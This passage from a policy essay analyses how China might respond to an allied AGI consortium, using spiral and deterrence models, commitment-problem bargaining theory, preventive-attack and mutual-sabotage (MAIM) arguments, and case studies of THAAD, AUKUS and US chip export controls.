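Katzke and Futerman's list leaves out the outcome that Aschenbrenner hopes for. China might understand the stakes, see the project clearly and expect to lose, but still prefer a deal to a war with a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman reply in part that Beijing might think it could keep a limited attack from escalating, but they do not show that it would prefer this gamble to a reasonable offer. They also assume without argument that states put survival first, because they aim to criticize the race on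 its supporters' own terms. Aschenbrenner, however, worries that China would use superintelligence for conquest. If he is right, Beijing would exploit restraint even if it felt safe.

Their payoffs also make trust look too easy. They give each side 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for restraining itself alone. By the earlier formula, the trust threshold is only 1/9, or 0.11, and they conclude that inspections could be far from perfect. Yet they describe being at an adversary's total mercy as a worst case. If restraining alone were worth −50 instead of 0, the threshold would be 51/59, or 0.86. The prospect of a decisive advantage makes both racing and trusting the wrong rival dangerous.

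Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about inspection than Vaynman and Volpe, although they use the same framework. They agree that rules for AI in general would probably fail. But they think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centers. They also think inspectors could examine it without learning much else, because the economy would not yet depend on it. They acknowledge that the project would stand out less if developers could spread training over many sites or get the same results with fewer chips. If companies also used those data centers to run commercial services, inspectors would learn business secrets.

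AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version for general readers, says China would have to choose between permanent subordination and military action. It also advises President Trump to force China to negotiate by taking a strong stand against superintelligence at home and abroad. Writers who fear a spiral can therefore still consider pressure useful, as long as the limit on superintelligence applies to both sides.

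### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark predicts that an entente would make China race, and he proposes national safety standards instead. In *The Hopium Wars* he compares these standards to the rules for medicines and aircraft. An AGI developer would have to give a numerical guarantee of safety, like the failure rates required for jet engines. The United States and China would later coordinate their standards and press other countries to follow.

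On this view, China would hold back even if it did not trust the allies, because no government wants to lose control of its own AI systems. Tegmark's reasoning implies that Chinese developers would slow down after a convincing demonstration of that danger, whatever the allies were doing.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of a government that takes the danger of superintelligence seriously but still builds it first. The government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that its rival will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds first. Beijing could make the same calculation about a consortium, and its estimate of the second risk would be much higher than 20 percent if the allies had just announced that they were building AGI.

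A reader commenting on *The Hopium Wars* says the crucial question is whether loss of control is a worse danger than permanent authoritarianism. Beijing would similarly weigh loss of control against permanent subordination to the allies. Tegmark's argument is most persuasive to a government that thinks nobody can control AGI, because winning would then be worth nothing.

### Racing as a self-fulfilling prophecy

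The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a country can create the rival it fears. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, which they attribute to supporters of racing, and change the payoffs in three steps:

| Step | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing adds dangers such as nuclear instability and rushed safety research | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
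| The winner may not gain a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers are meant only as rankings, but the table shows that the last step matters most. The added dangers leave racing as the better choice whatever the other side does. After the third row, restraint is as good as racing only if the other side is certain to hold back, and it is never better. The last row turns the game into a stag hunt. The conclusion therefore depends on cooperation being worth more than an unopposed lead, which a greedy government would deny.

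Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a country should race if its rival is certain to. They think such certainty is unrealistic because a rival is less likely to race if others hold back. In 2025 they saw no race to AGI under way, because governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers moved freely between countries, and companies released many leading models openly. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no evidence in Chinese rhetoric or investment that China was pursuing such a race.

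The evidence that China was not racing to build AGI by 2025 counts against the claim that it would race whatever the allies did. It also counts against a simple spiral model, in which American pressure alone would have made China race. Washington had restricted chip sales since 2022, and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Perhaps Chinese leaders did not yet think AGI was near, or did not see a commission's advice as a real threat. A consortium with money and data centers would be a stronger test.

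### Xiao Qian's view from Beijing

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing applies Herz's concept of the security dilemma to AI and finds several of its features in the rivalry between China and the United States. No binding treaty or authority governs AI, and each side is unsure what the other wants. Washington has tightened controls on investment and exports in the name of national security, which China sees as an effort to contain it and preserve American hegemony. Xiao also counts exclusive technology alliances among the signs of the dilemma and says they have not made the world safer.

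The article also mentions Chinese policies that alarmed Washington, including the Belt and Road Initiative and Made in China 2025, an industrial plan for advanced technology. As a remedy, Xiao proposes managed competition, in which the two countries would tell each other which areas were too sensitive for cooperation, stop expanding those areas, and work together on AI safety. Xiao cites the understanding between Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

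If Xiao's reading is typical of official thinking, Beijing would treat a consortium as more of the containment it already sees, and its offers to negotiate would resemble these proposals. But a greedy government would be just as happy for a scholar to argue that American alliances cause insecurity. The article is a public statement that requires no sacrifice from Beijing, so it reveals little about what Chinese leaders believe. It does show that the spiral argument is known in Beijing, and that a Chinese author can make it while acknowledging that Chinese actions alarmed others.

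Americans can find the same complaint closer to home in *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, which criticizes Amodei for never discussing the security dilemma and says his hostility toward China makes an arms spiral more likely. Amodei later called for verified coordination with China, but he still wants a lead over it, and a frightened Beijing would pay more attention to that.

### Letting others pay for the lead

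Mueller suggests that Beijing might let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy the technology, which neither model predicts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this might succeed because catching up is easier than leading if each improvement takes more resources than the last. They also point out that a follower can train its AI model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. Katzke and Futerman add that a country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, which would make being first less important.

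Suppose each new generation of AI costs the leader $100 billion and a follower can copy it six months later for $10 billion. Over five generations the leader spends $500 billion and the follower $50 billion, so following is the better choice if being six months late costs China less than $450 billion in total. That seems plausible for chatbots and factory software. Following would be a terrible choice if six months were enough for the allies to gain permanent military superiority.

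A follower would build power plants and chip factories, spy on the allies, recruit engineers and promote the use of AI in ordinary businesses. It would not need a crash program or have much reason to skip safety tests. To outsiders, its spying would look like the first move of a greedy state and its factories like preparation for a race. It could also decide to race late, since a stolen model that could do AI research would let it try to overtake the leader.

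Beijing can keep up by following only while the leader's technology leaks. If the consortium achieved the security that MacAskill wants, Beijing would have to race, make a deal or accept falling behind. Supporters of a lead are right to demand strict security, but it could push Beijing from following patiently into the crash program that those supporters want to avoid.

### What would tell the models apart

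Whether frightened or greedy, Chinese leaders would probably spend more on AI, bring the laboratories closer to the state, spy on the consortium and look for partners. They would also offer to talk. Suppose the allies think fear and greed are equally likely, and that a greedy government would launch a build-up with probability 0.95 and a frightened one with probability 0.90. If China launches one, the probability that it is greedy rises only from 0.50 to 0.51. The build-up would therefore prove neither that China is ambitious nor that the consortium had frightened Beijing.

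Other observations would be more informative:

| What the allies do or learn | If Beijing is frightened | If Beijing is greedy | If Beijing is following |
|---|---|---|---|
| They ease pressure but keep their lead | Its effort falls after a delay | Its effort continues or grows | It changes little, except to buy any chips on offer |
| Their lead grows and looks secure | Its effort rises | It starts to bargain | It changes little while copying still works |
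| They pause training, and China can confirm it | It slows down too | It uses the pause to catch up | It slows down because there is less to copy |
| They see its private assessments | Officials fear attack or subversion | Officials expect no attack and discuss what they can gain | Officials discuss the cost of copying |

The second row is the clearest test because the two models predict opposite responses to a growing lead. But a frightened government might give up if it thought the race was hopeless, and a greedy one might make a last effort before it lost its chance. Effort also changes slowly, so Beijing may finish a data center long after the pressure that prompted it has gone.

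Chinese effort might also rise with allied pressure because advances in AI caused both. A breakthrough could persuade Washington to tighten its controls and Beijing to spend more at the same time, even if neither was responding to the other. The best evidence would come from changes in pressure unrelated to technology, such as a new American president relaxing the controls for domestic reasons.

A matched pause would be only weak evidence that China is frightened. Suppose the allies think China is equally likely to be frightened, greedy or a follower. They expect a frightened China to match their pause with probability 0.6, a greedy one with probability 0.2 and a follower with probability 0.8. If China slows down, the probability that it is greedy falls from 33 to about 13 percent, but the probability that it is frightened rises only to about 38 percent, because a follower would probably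 have slowed down too. The categories also overlap, since a greedy government may follow for years if it gives up little by doing so. The allies could learn more from what China did with its idle chips, or from whether it kept to an agreed limit once it stood to gain by breaking it.

Beijing's private assessments would be the most direct evidence, as such assessments were when Jervis reexamined the Cold War. If officials complained of encirclement in public but told one another that the allies were harmless and divided, the complaints would be a bargaining tactic. If they expressed the same fear in private, that would strongly support the spiral model. Historians usually see such records decades later. Intelligence agencies may get some sooner, but a stolen memorandum may reflect one faction's views, and officials may write about encirclement because their leaders want to hear about it, whether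 or not they believe in it themselves.

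## When the danger is the shift in power itself

The spiral and deterrence models are both about what a rival wants now. A government can judge that correctly and still have a reason to attack, if it thinks nobody can guarantee how the rival will behave once it is stronger. Suppose Beijing read the allies' private assessments and found that the allies wanted only safety. On the spiral model, most of Beijing's fear should then disappear. But AGI might still make the allies overwhelmingly strong, and the officials who wrote the assessments might have left office by then.

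### The commitment problem

A state that is about to become stronger often cannot make a binding promise not to use its new strength later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) described it while addressing the puzzle of why states go to war at all. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting.

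Governments may miss that settlement because each has reason to hide what it knows about itself. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance. The Japanese could not correct the Russian estimate without revealing how they planned to win.

In Fearon's account, a commitment problem can cause war even when states understand each other's motives perfectly and those motives never change. The danger comes from changes in how much each state could gain by force. Leaders who accept an even split when each side is equally likely to win a war may demand more when they are sure to win.

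Fearon separates two versions of the problem, preemptive war and preventive war. In a preemptive war, a state attacks because whoever strikes first has an advantage. He compares this to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated meetings do not help, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly does not survive to the next one. In a preventive war, a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon thinks this motive is more common, and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

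Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism causes several kinds of commitment problem. A rising state has to buy off a rival that is still strong enough to fight. The rising state can offer everything it has today, plus whatever it will have no reason to take back tomorrow. If power shifts far enough and fast enough, that total is less than the rival could get by fighting at once. Powell compares a peace settlement to arbitration, which is cheaper than going to court but is worth little if the loser can ignore the ruling.

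The same reasoning applies to things that states cannot divide, which may include a monopoly on AGI. Powell points out that two states could still draw lots for such a prize, with the same odds of winning as in a war but without the destruction. But the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

### When prevention pays

Suppose China and the allies dispute something worth 100 a year. Each holds half, and both look ten years ahead. A war now would give each side an even chance of taking everything, worth 50 a year on average, but each would lose 20 a year to the fighting. Fighting now is worth 30 a year to each side, or 300 in total. After the first year, the allies will have AGI. They could then take 90 a year by force with almost no losses, so China expects to keep only 10 a year.

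If China waits, it gets 50 in the first year and 10 in each of the other nine, for a total of 140. It does better by fighting, although a war leaves the two sides with 600 between them instead of 1,000.

Giving China the whole 100 in the first year would not prevent the war, because it would raise China's total only to 190, which is less than the 300 it expects from fighting. If the allies instead kept a promise to leave China 40 a year after they have AGI, China would get 410 and the allies 590, more than either would get from a war. But once the allies could take 90 a year, they would have no reason to settle for 60, so China would expect them to break the promise even if the leaders who made it were sincere.

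Powell states the condition for war in general terms. Leaving out his adjustment for the lower value of future benefits, it is:

*M₁(next year) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]*

*M₁* is what the rising state could secure by force, *M₂* is what the declining state could secure, and *B* is the total value of the good. The left side is the size of the shift, and the right side is what the two states would save by avoiding war. In the example, the allies could secure 300 by fighting now and 810 a year later. China fights because this shift of 510 is larger than the 400 that peace would save.

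Small changes to the example remove the motive:

| Case | Value to China of fighting now | Value to China of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 300 | 140 |
| Smaller shift: China keeps 35 a year after it | 300 | 365 |
| Costlier war: fighting costs China 40 a year | 100 | 140 |
| Slower shift: China's share falls by 4 each year | 300 | 320 |

In the last row China ends the decade with 14 a year, almost as little as in the first. It still does better to wait, because it keeps much more in the meantime. A slow shift also lets the allies compensate China for each year's loss as it happens, since China could fight nearly as well the next year. The result depends on how far ahead Beijing looks. Over twenty years, the same slow decline would make waiting worth 420 and fighting 600, so the allies would have to slow the shift further or make concessions along the way.

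Delaying a sudden shift in power has a different effect from slowing it. If the allies were going to get AGI in one jump after five years, China would have no reason to attack this year but a strong reason to attack in the fifth year.

The example also assumes that the allies would certainly use their strength. If Beijing thought they might leave it with its half, it would fight only if it put the chance of exploitation above about 56 percent. So trust still matters, but Beijing would have to trust the allies' future governments.

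### Whether the allies could bind themselves

The founders of a consortium would choose how fast to build AGI, whereas many rising powers cannot easily stop their populations or economies from growing. The allies could therefore bargain with China over the shift in power itself, by agreeing to move slowly or to let China advance at the same pace. Beijing would need a way to verify that they were keeping the agreement, and the allies would have to give up much of the lead that their supporters want.

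The founders might also build a commitment into the AI. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that the United States could give its models rules against helping to overthrow foreign governments and require them to block attempts to build a successor without the same safeguard. A future president could withdraw from a treaty alone, but would need the AI's help to misuse the AI. MacAskill's draft has a weaker rule, which would keep the AI from being loyal to one country. Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such strict limits on itself. China would also have to believe that nobody had kept a copy without the rule.

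A third possibility is that using force would still bring substantial losses even for the stronger side. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that lets the United States win any confrontation from one that lets it win with negligible losses. If it had only the first, Washington might still prefer trade to a confrontation. In the worked example, suppose the allies would lose 20 a year by using force after the shift. They would then gain nothing by going to war instead of keeping a promise to leave China 30 a year. If they kept that promise, waiting would be worth 320 to China, slightly more than fighting.

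China's nuclear weapons are the most obvious thing that could keep a war very damaging for the allies. If Fearon is right about them, Beijing has much less reason to attack to protect its independence, and fighting a nuclear-armed alliance to protect anything less than independence would do China great harm.

### Preventive attack in the race to AGI

A preventive attack is force or sabotage that a state uses now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Karl Mueller calls it the path to war most closely linked to the AGI race. The target might be data centers, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves or the people who build them.

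States have attacked rivals' nuclear programs to prevent a shift in power. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

According to the political scientist Jack Levy, a state may attack a rising rival even when the shift in power is limited and the rival would not overtake it. This happens most often when the rival is about to cross an important military threshold, and the clearest example is acquiring nuclear weapons. Levy also notes that a state with a preventive motive may try to make its rival fire first. He cites the view that German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilize first.

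Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, study how these pressures might apply to AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables they consider most important:

- what kind of shift in power the state expects
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
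- whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable, including excessive demands once the rival is stronger

They find that the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if the change is fast and the first country's advantage lasts. Clark concludes that slow diffusion of AI through economies and armies would lower the risk, because leaders would think they had time to catch up. This matches the slow shift in the worked example.

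MacAskill's plan scores high on the first variable, because it aims for at least a temporary monopoly and far larger training runs. The third variable makes an attack less likely, because attacking would risk war with several American allies as well as the United States. The remaining two depend on the project's defenses and on Beijing's view of the allies.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's 1995 argument to superintelligence and argues that the risk is significant, mainly because of commitment problems. The two may differ partly in what they assume about AGI. The commitment problem is worst when a lead is sudden and permanent, and Burdette and Demelash treat the expectation of such a lead as one of several beliefs leaders might hold.

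Their other main finding is less comforting for Beijing. They think a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If so, the greater danger may come after the consortium succeeds, when the allies could use their new strength to stop China from building its own AGI. A possible reason, based on the worked example, is that the allies can use force at little loss to themselves only after the shift. A Chinese planner who accepted this finding would expect China to lose independent access to AGI as well as the race, so waiting would look worse.

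Beijing might also attack for a reason unrelated to allied aims. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that a great power may fear not only subjugation by its rival, but also that superintelligence will threaten everyone once someone releases it. A promise to respect Chinese sovereignty would not address the second fear, but a pause for safety might address both if Beijing could confirm it.

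### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller sorts the ways of discouraging a preventive attack into three approaches. He writes mainly about the United States and China deterring each other, but a consortium would face the same choices.

| Approach | How it discourages attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | The attack will probably fail, because the targets are hidden, hardened or easy to replace, or because the defender has already weakened the attacker | The defender pays in advance, and the attacker can look for whatever remains exposed |
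| Threaten and respond | Retaliation would make the attack too costly | The attacker may doubt the threat or expect to avoid blame |
| Reassure and reward | Leaving the project alone is better than attacking it | The attacker may doubt that the benefits will last |

Protection works poorly against attacks that cost almost nothing. An invasion is expensive even if it fails, but a government may try a cheap cyberattack even when it is unlikely to succeed, because it has little to lose. This is why Mueller says that a strategy of making attacks fail still depends on attacks not being cheap.

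Threats of retaliation are most believable against large attacks. Nobody could bomb American data centers anonymously, and a campaign big enough to cripple American AI would risk nuclear war. Small or deniable attacks are harder to deter. Washington could announce exactly which acts it would punish, but an opponent might then carry out attacks just short of those.

Threatening China's AI in return would not be enough either, because a state losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI in exchange for equal damage to the leader's. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for an opponent's queen, and cites *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). The allies would therefore need to threaten something else that Beijing valued, but the larger the threat, the more Beijing might doubt that they would carry it out.

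Reassurance addresses desperation more directly than threats do. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders chose a disastrous war because they found the available peace terms so unattractive. Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AGI race might feel the same. But the commitment problem weakens rewards more than it weakens threats, since the allies could withdraw the rewards once they no longer feared an attack.

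The allies could use parts of all three approaches, but some parts conflict. Leaving the project open to attack might reassure China that the allies would have to behave well, but protecting it would remove that reassurance. Retaliation requires forces that can attack, and those forces may frighten Beijing. Preemption would do the most harm, because if the allies sabotaged Chinese systems to protect their own project, Beijing could reasonably conclude that war had begun.

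Mueller finds some measures that avoid these conflicts, such as spare capacity and better ways to identify attackers. He also advises a country that leads the race not to oversell AGI's military potential. He admits that governments have limited influence here, because companies that want investment have strong reasons to exaggerate. A consortium that had to persuade nine parliaments to pay for enormous data centers would have similar reasons.

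Frelinger and Mueller would focus on surviving the transition, whoever leads it. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. If China did the same, it would have less to lose from an allied lead. The allies might therefore benefit if China's nuclear forces stayed secure, even though they would rather those forces did not exist.

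### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, because any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other. Under MAIM the threat is only to the project, although an attack could lead to a wider war.

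In this arrangement China would deter the consortium, whereas American writers usually ask how the United States can deter China. It would deal with the commitment problem by preventing the shift in power, so Beijing would not have to rely on what the allies promised to do afterward.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the argument into three claims about an American project and gives his own estimate for each:

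- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
- If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
- If so, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these estimates gives roughly a 25 percent chance that MAIM will describe events accurately. The estimates are one person's judgments, but they show that MAIM depends on several conditions all holding. With a consortium, the first probability would probably rise, since the founders would openly seek a monopoly. The second might fall because China would have more countries to fight. The third might rise because Japan and South Korea would urge Washington to avoid a war near them.

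Delaney separates this forecast from the recommendation that governments try to create such a balance. Under the recommendation, the United States and China would advance slowly together, and each would know that the other could stop a sudden bid for dominance. Both would have to accept limits. If China sabotaged the consortium while racing ahead itself, the allies would probably retaliate.

### Objections and replies

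Critics of MAIM doubt that China would see the danger in time, know when to act, or keep the conflict small. Delaney sets out their objections alongside replies, drawing partly on Hendrycks and Khoja's answer to the critics and adding some points of his own.

China might not see the shift in power coming. A sudden breakthrough in methods might give no warning, many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, and even good spies cannot say what an unprecedented technology will do. The counterargument is that progress has been fairly steady, that superintelligence would probably take months or years to emerge after AI began to automate research, and that American laboratories cannot keep China's spies out.

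The last part of this reply fits today's companies better than a consortium with the strict security MacAskill wants. Delaney notes that people who favor MAIM might oppose the highest level of security because they want rivals to be able to see what is happening. Without that visibility, China might attack because of a false alarm, or fail to act when it had real cause.

A red line is harder to draw for an AI project than for a nuclear launch, because a launch is a single event and an AI project becomes dangerous gradually. The developer could add chips and lengthen training runs a little at a time, so that no step seemed worth a war. One reply is that uncertainty about a red line can also deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably take more risks if it knew that nobody would shoot. China could also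 show where its limits were by starting with small attacks and escalating.

The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because a slow shift removes the motive for war in the worked example. If waiting one more month would always harm China less than attacking, China may never attack, and the allies may keep going. That would avoid a war, but MAIM would not have stopped the project. Uncertainty works best against an act that the other side can repeat or abandon, such as a flight near a border, and the allies could do neither with a permanent lead in AI.

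China might fear retaliation too much to act, or the allies might think it was bluffing and ignore its warnings. An attack on data centers could also do more damage than China intended, because businesses and armed forces rely on them too. Defenders of this strategy answer that the public in democracies would much rather negotiate than risk nuclear war, and that China would have good reason to start with the mildest measures. But an attack mild enough for China to deny would be a poor warning, because the allies might blame criminals or an accident, and China could not explain its red line without admitting to the attack.

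Sabotage might not stop the allies, who could move their training to protected sites or spread it over many of them. The reply is that most computing power now sits in a few vulnerable places, and that protecting it would take time and money, which might let China catch up. Sabotage could also make the allies doubt that they could trust their own AI with military work.

Advice about where to build data centers shows how hard it is to combine MAIM with ordinary deterrence. Supporters of MAIM might put them in remote places, so that an attack would kill few people and the conflict could stay small. Mueller mentions the opposite idea of putting likely targets near civilians, so that an attacker has more reason to fear escalation. The choice depends on whether the founders want China to be able to sabotage the data centers safely.

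### Whether spreading the project makes it safer

MacAskill's plan to spread the data centers among the founders would protect the project, because an attack confined to one country would leave at least half the computing power untouched. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, according to Clark.

A consortium would also combine its members' money, chip supplies and expertise, which could make the expected shift larger. The two effects pull in opposite directions. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage works, *L* the yearly loss that success would spare China, and *c* the yearly cost of the attack, including retaliation. Sabotage pays when:

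*sL > c*

The following numbers are again only illustrations:

| Project | *s* | *L* | *sL* | *c* | Does sabotage pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 0.60 | 30 | 18 | 20 | No |
| Allies pool resources but keep the sites concentrated | 0.60 | 40 | 24 | 20 | Yes |
| They also spread the sites | 0.45 | 40 | 18 | 20 | No |
| They also make retaliation more likely | 0.45 | 40 | 18 | 25 | No |

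Going from 30 to 40 raises the possible loss by a third. To cancel that, the allies would have to cut an attack's chance of success by a quarter or raise its cost by a third. Whether they could would depend on where the sites were, how well each worked without the others, and how much of the project China could damage at once.

Adding more countries could also give an attacker more targets to choose from. Beijing might consider sabotage safer in a small member state than on American soil, because it would doubt that Washington would risk a war over a foreign data center. It could look for the member with the weakest security. If that weakness let China steal the model instead of attacking it, China would have less fear of falling behind, but the allies would lose much of the lead they built the project to gain.

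Spreading out data centers does not protect the parts of the supply chain that remain concentrated, such as Taiwan's chip factories. China also uses chips from Taiwan, so disrupting that supply would hurt it too, which gives it one reason to leave the factories alone. Cutting off China's access to those chips as a penalty for refusing the consortium's terms could weaken or remove that reason.

The benefits of dispersal come mostly from having several sites and several governments ready to respond, while the larger expected shift in power comes mostly from the enormous training runs. The founders could therefore get those benefits without the larger shift by dispersing a project of ordinary size.

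Announcing the consortium would lead Beijing to expect a large shift in power years before the dispersed data centers were ready. An attack would be most likely to work during those years, while the computing power was still concentrated in the United States. The founders could shorten this period of danger by building the dispersed data centers, and agreeing on how they would respond to an attack on any of them, before committing to the largest training runs.

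## What China's responses to earlier allied projects show

Washington and its allies have excluded China from other joint projects, and Beijing's responses are the closest available evidence of how it would treat a consortium. Five are well documented: a missile-defense radar in South Korea, the AUKUS submarine pact, the controls on exports of advanced chips, American missile defense, and the supply-chain pact Pax Silica. This evidence is weak because none of the cases involves AGI and the five were hand-picked. They are not a fair sample, since a project that Beijing ignored would probably not have become well known. Chinese statements may also be bargaining moves, so better evidence comes from what Beijing did, what it was willing to lose, and whether it had started before the allies acted.

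### The THAAD radar in South Korea

In July 2016, six months after a North Korean nuclear test, the United States and South Korea announced that they would deploy Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), which shoots down missiles near the end of their flight. They said the system would be aimed only at North Korea. China's foreign ministry replied that the deployment would seriously damage China's strategic security.

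Chinese missiles bound for the United States would fly far out of the interceptors' reach. Beijing objected mainly to the radar. It covers several hundred kilometers when guiding interceptors, but with different software it can watch for launches perhaps 2,000 kilometers away, well inside China. Chinese specialists worried that it would see missiles from behind as they released their decoys, which would help American defenses pick out the real warheads. Outsiders could not be sure which software the operators were running, and Beijing would have the same difficulty with a general-purpose AI model.

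China punished South Korea but not the United States for deploying the THAAD missile-defense system. After the Lotte company gave up a golf course for the site in February 2017, Chinese inspectors closed more than 70 of Lotte's roughly 110 stores in China, citing fire safety. Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea, and the number of Chinese visitors fell from about 8.1 million in 2016 to 4.2 million in 2017. The Hyundai Research Institute, a South Korean think tank, estimated South Korea's loss at 8.5 trillion won, or about $7.5 billion. China did not restrict imports of the Korean memory chips its factories needed, and South Korea's total exports to China rose that year.

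Although the radar stayed, the dispute eased in October 2017, when South Korea's foreign minister told parliament that Seoul was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join an American missile-defense network, and would not turn its cooperation with the United States and Japan into a three-way alliance.

Fear explains those terms fairly well, since they would keep the radar from becoming part of a larger system. It explains less well why China had reacted mildly to two similar radars in Japan, or why it did not take up American offers of a technical briefing. The deterrence model does better because it predicts that China would press an exposed ally. It also predicts that a concession would bring a further demand. In 2022 the Chinese foreign ministry claimed that Seoul had also promised to restrict its use of the existing battery, which Seoul denied. But a frightened government might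 have done the same if it thought that South Korea might yield and Washington never would. On either explanation, the consortium members with the most trade to lose should expect to be pressured first.

### AUKUS

On September 15, 2021, Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a pact under which Australia would acquire at least eight conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. American officials said the pact was not aimed at any one country. A second part covers joint work on advanced military technology, including AI. All three members are founders in MacAskill's plan.

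China's foreign ministry called AUKUS irresponsible and said it would feed an arms race and undermine nuclear nonproliferation. One day after the pact was announced, China applied to join the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, which includes Australia and Japan and admits new members only by consensus. In September 2022 China proposed a resolution against AUKUS at the International Atomic Energy Agency, then withdrew it for lack of support. It was still objecting in May 2025. Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers* summarizes a joint statement by the two countries that criticized the pact for developing military infrastructure related to nuclear forces in the South Pacific's nuclear-free zone.

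China added little economic pressure, partly because it had already applied so much. In 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, China began restricting Australian barley, wine, coal and other goods worth about A$20 billion a year. It lifted most of these restrictions in 2023 and 2024, while the submarine plan went ahead.

In a simple spiral, Beijing would have increased its pressure on Australia as the pact took shape. The deterrence model fits better, because Australia did not give way and found other buyers for many of the goods, and the pressure ended. But Australia also elected a new government in May 2022 that spoke to Beijing more politely, and the change of tone may have mattered as much as the refusal to give way.

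The slow timetable is another possible explanation. Australia expects its first submarines in the early 2030s, and Powell argues that a gradual shift in power gives a rival little reason for drastic action now. A consortium that hoped to have AGI within a few years would not have that advantage.

### The chip controls

Of the five projects, the chip controls have the aim closest to a consortium's. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said that in technologies such as advanced chips the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible", abandoning an older policy of staying a couple of generations ahead. The controls followed on October 7. Kot says they were broad because Washington had difficulty separating civilian buyers from military ones, but Beijing called them an abuse of national security meant to hold China back.

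| Date | American or allied step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China | Files a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict chipmaking equipment | Bars products of the American chipmaker Micron from key infrastructure; requires licenses to export gallium and germanium |
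| December 2024 | Washington widens the controls | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day |
| April 2025 | Washington announces global tariffs | Restricts exports of seven rare earths |
| September–October 2025 | Washington extends its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies | Broadens the rare-earth controls |
| October–November 2025 | Washington suspends the affiliates rule for a year | Suspends the October controls and the mineral ban for a year |

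For two years China did little that hurt the United States. From late 2024 it answered nearly every US step in kind, and it stopped when Washington did. According to The Telegraph India's *Trump and Xi announce pause on rare earth controls*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had traded suspensions, although China's April controls on seven rare earths remained in force.

This looks like a spiral that both sides could halt, but it also looks like deterrence with the roles reversed, since China made threats, carried them out and won a concession. *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says China's export controls "helped pressure Washington to back down". David Meale of the consultancy Eurasia Group, quoted in GZERO Media's *The gaps in the Trump-Xi trade truce* (2025), thought neither country had the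 upper hand because each could cause the other intolerable pain. Chinese leaders may have learned that firmness works on the United States.

If countries in the agreement withhold chips from those outside it, as MacAskill proposes, China can withhold materials in return. The Straits Times cites US government estimates that in 2025 China produced 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite.

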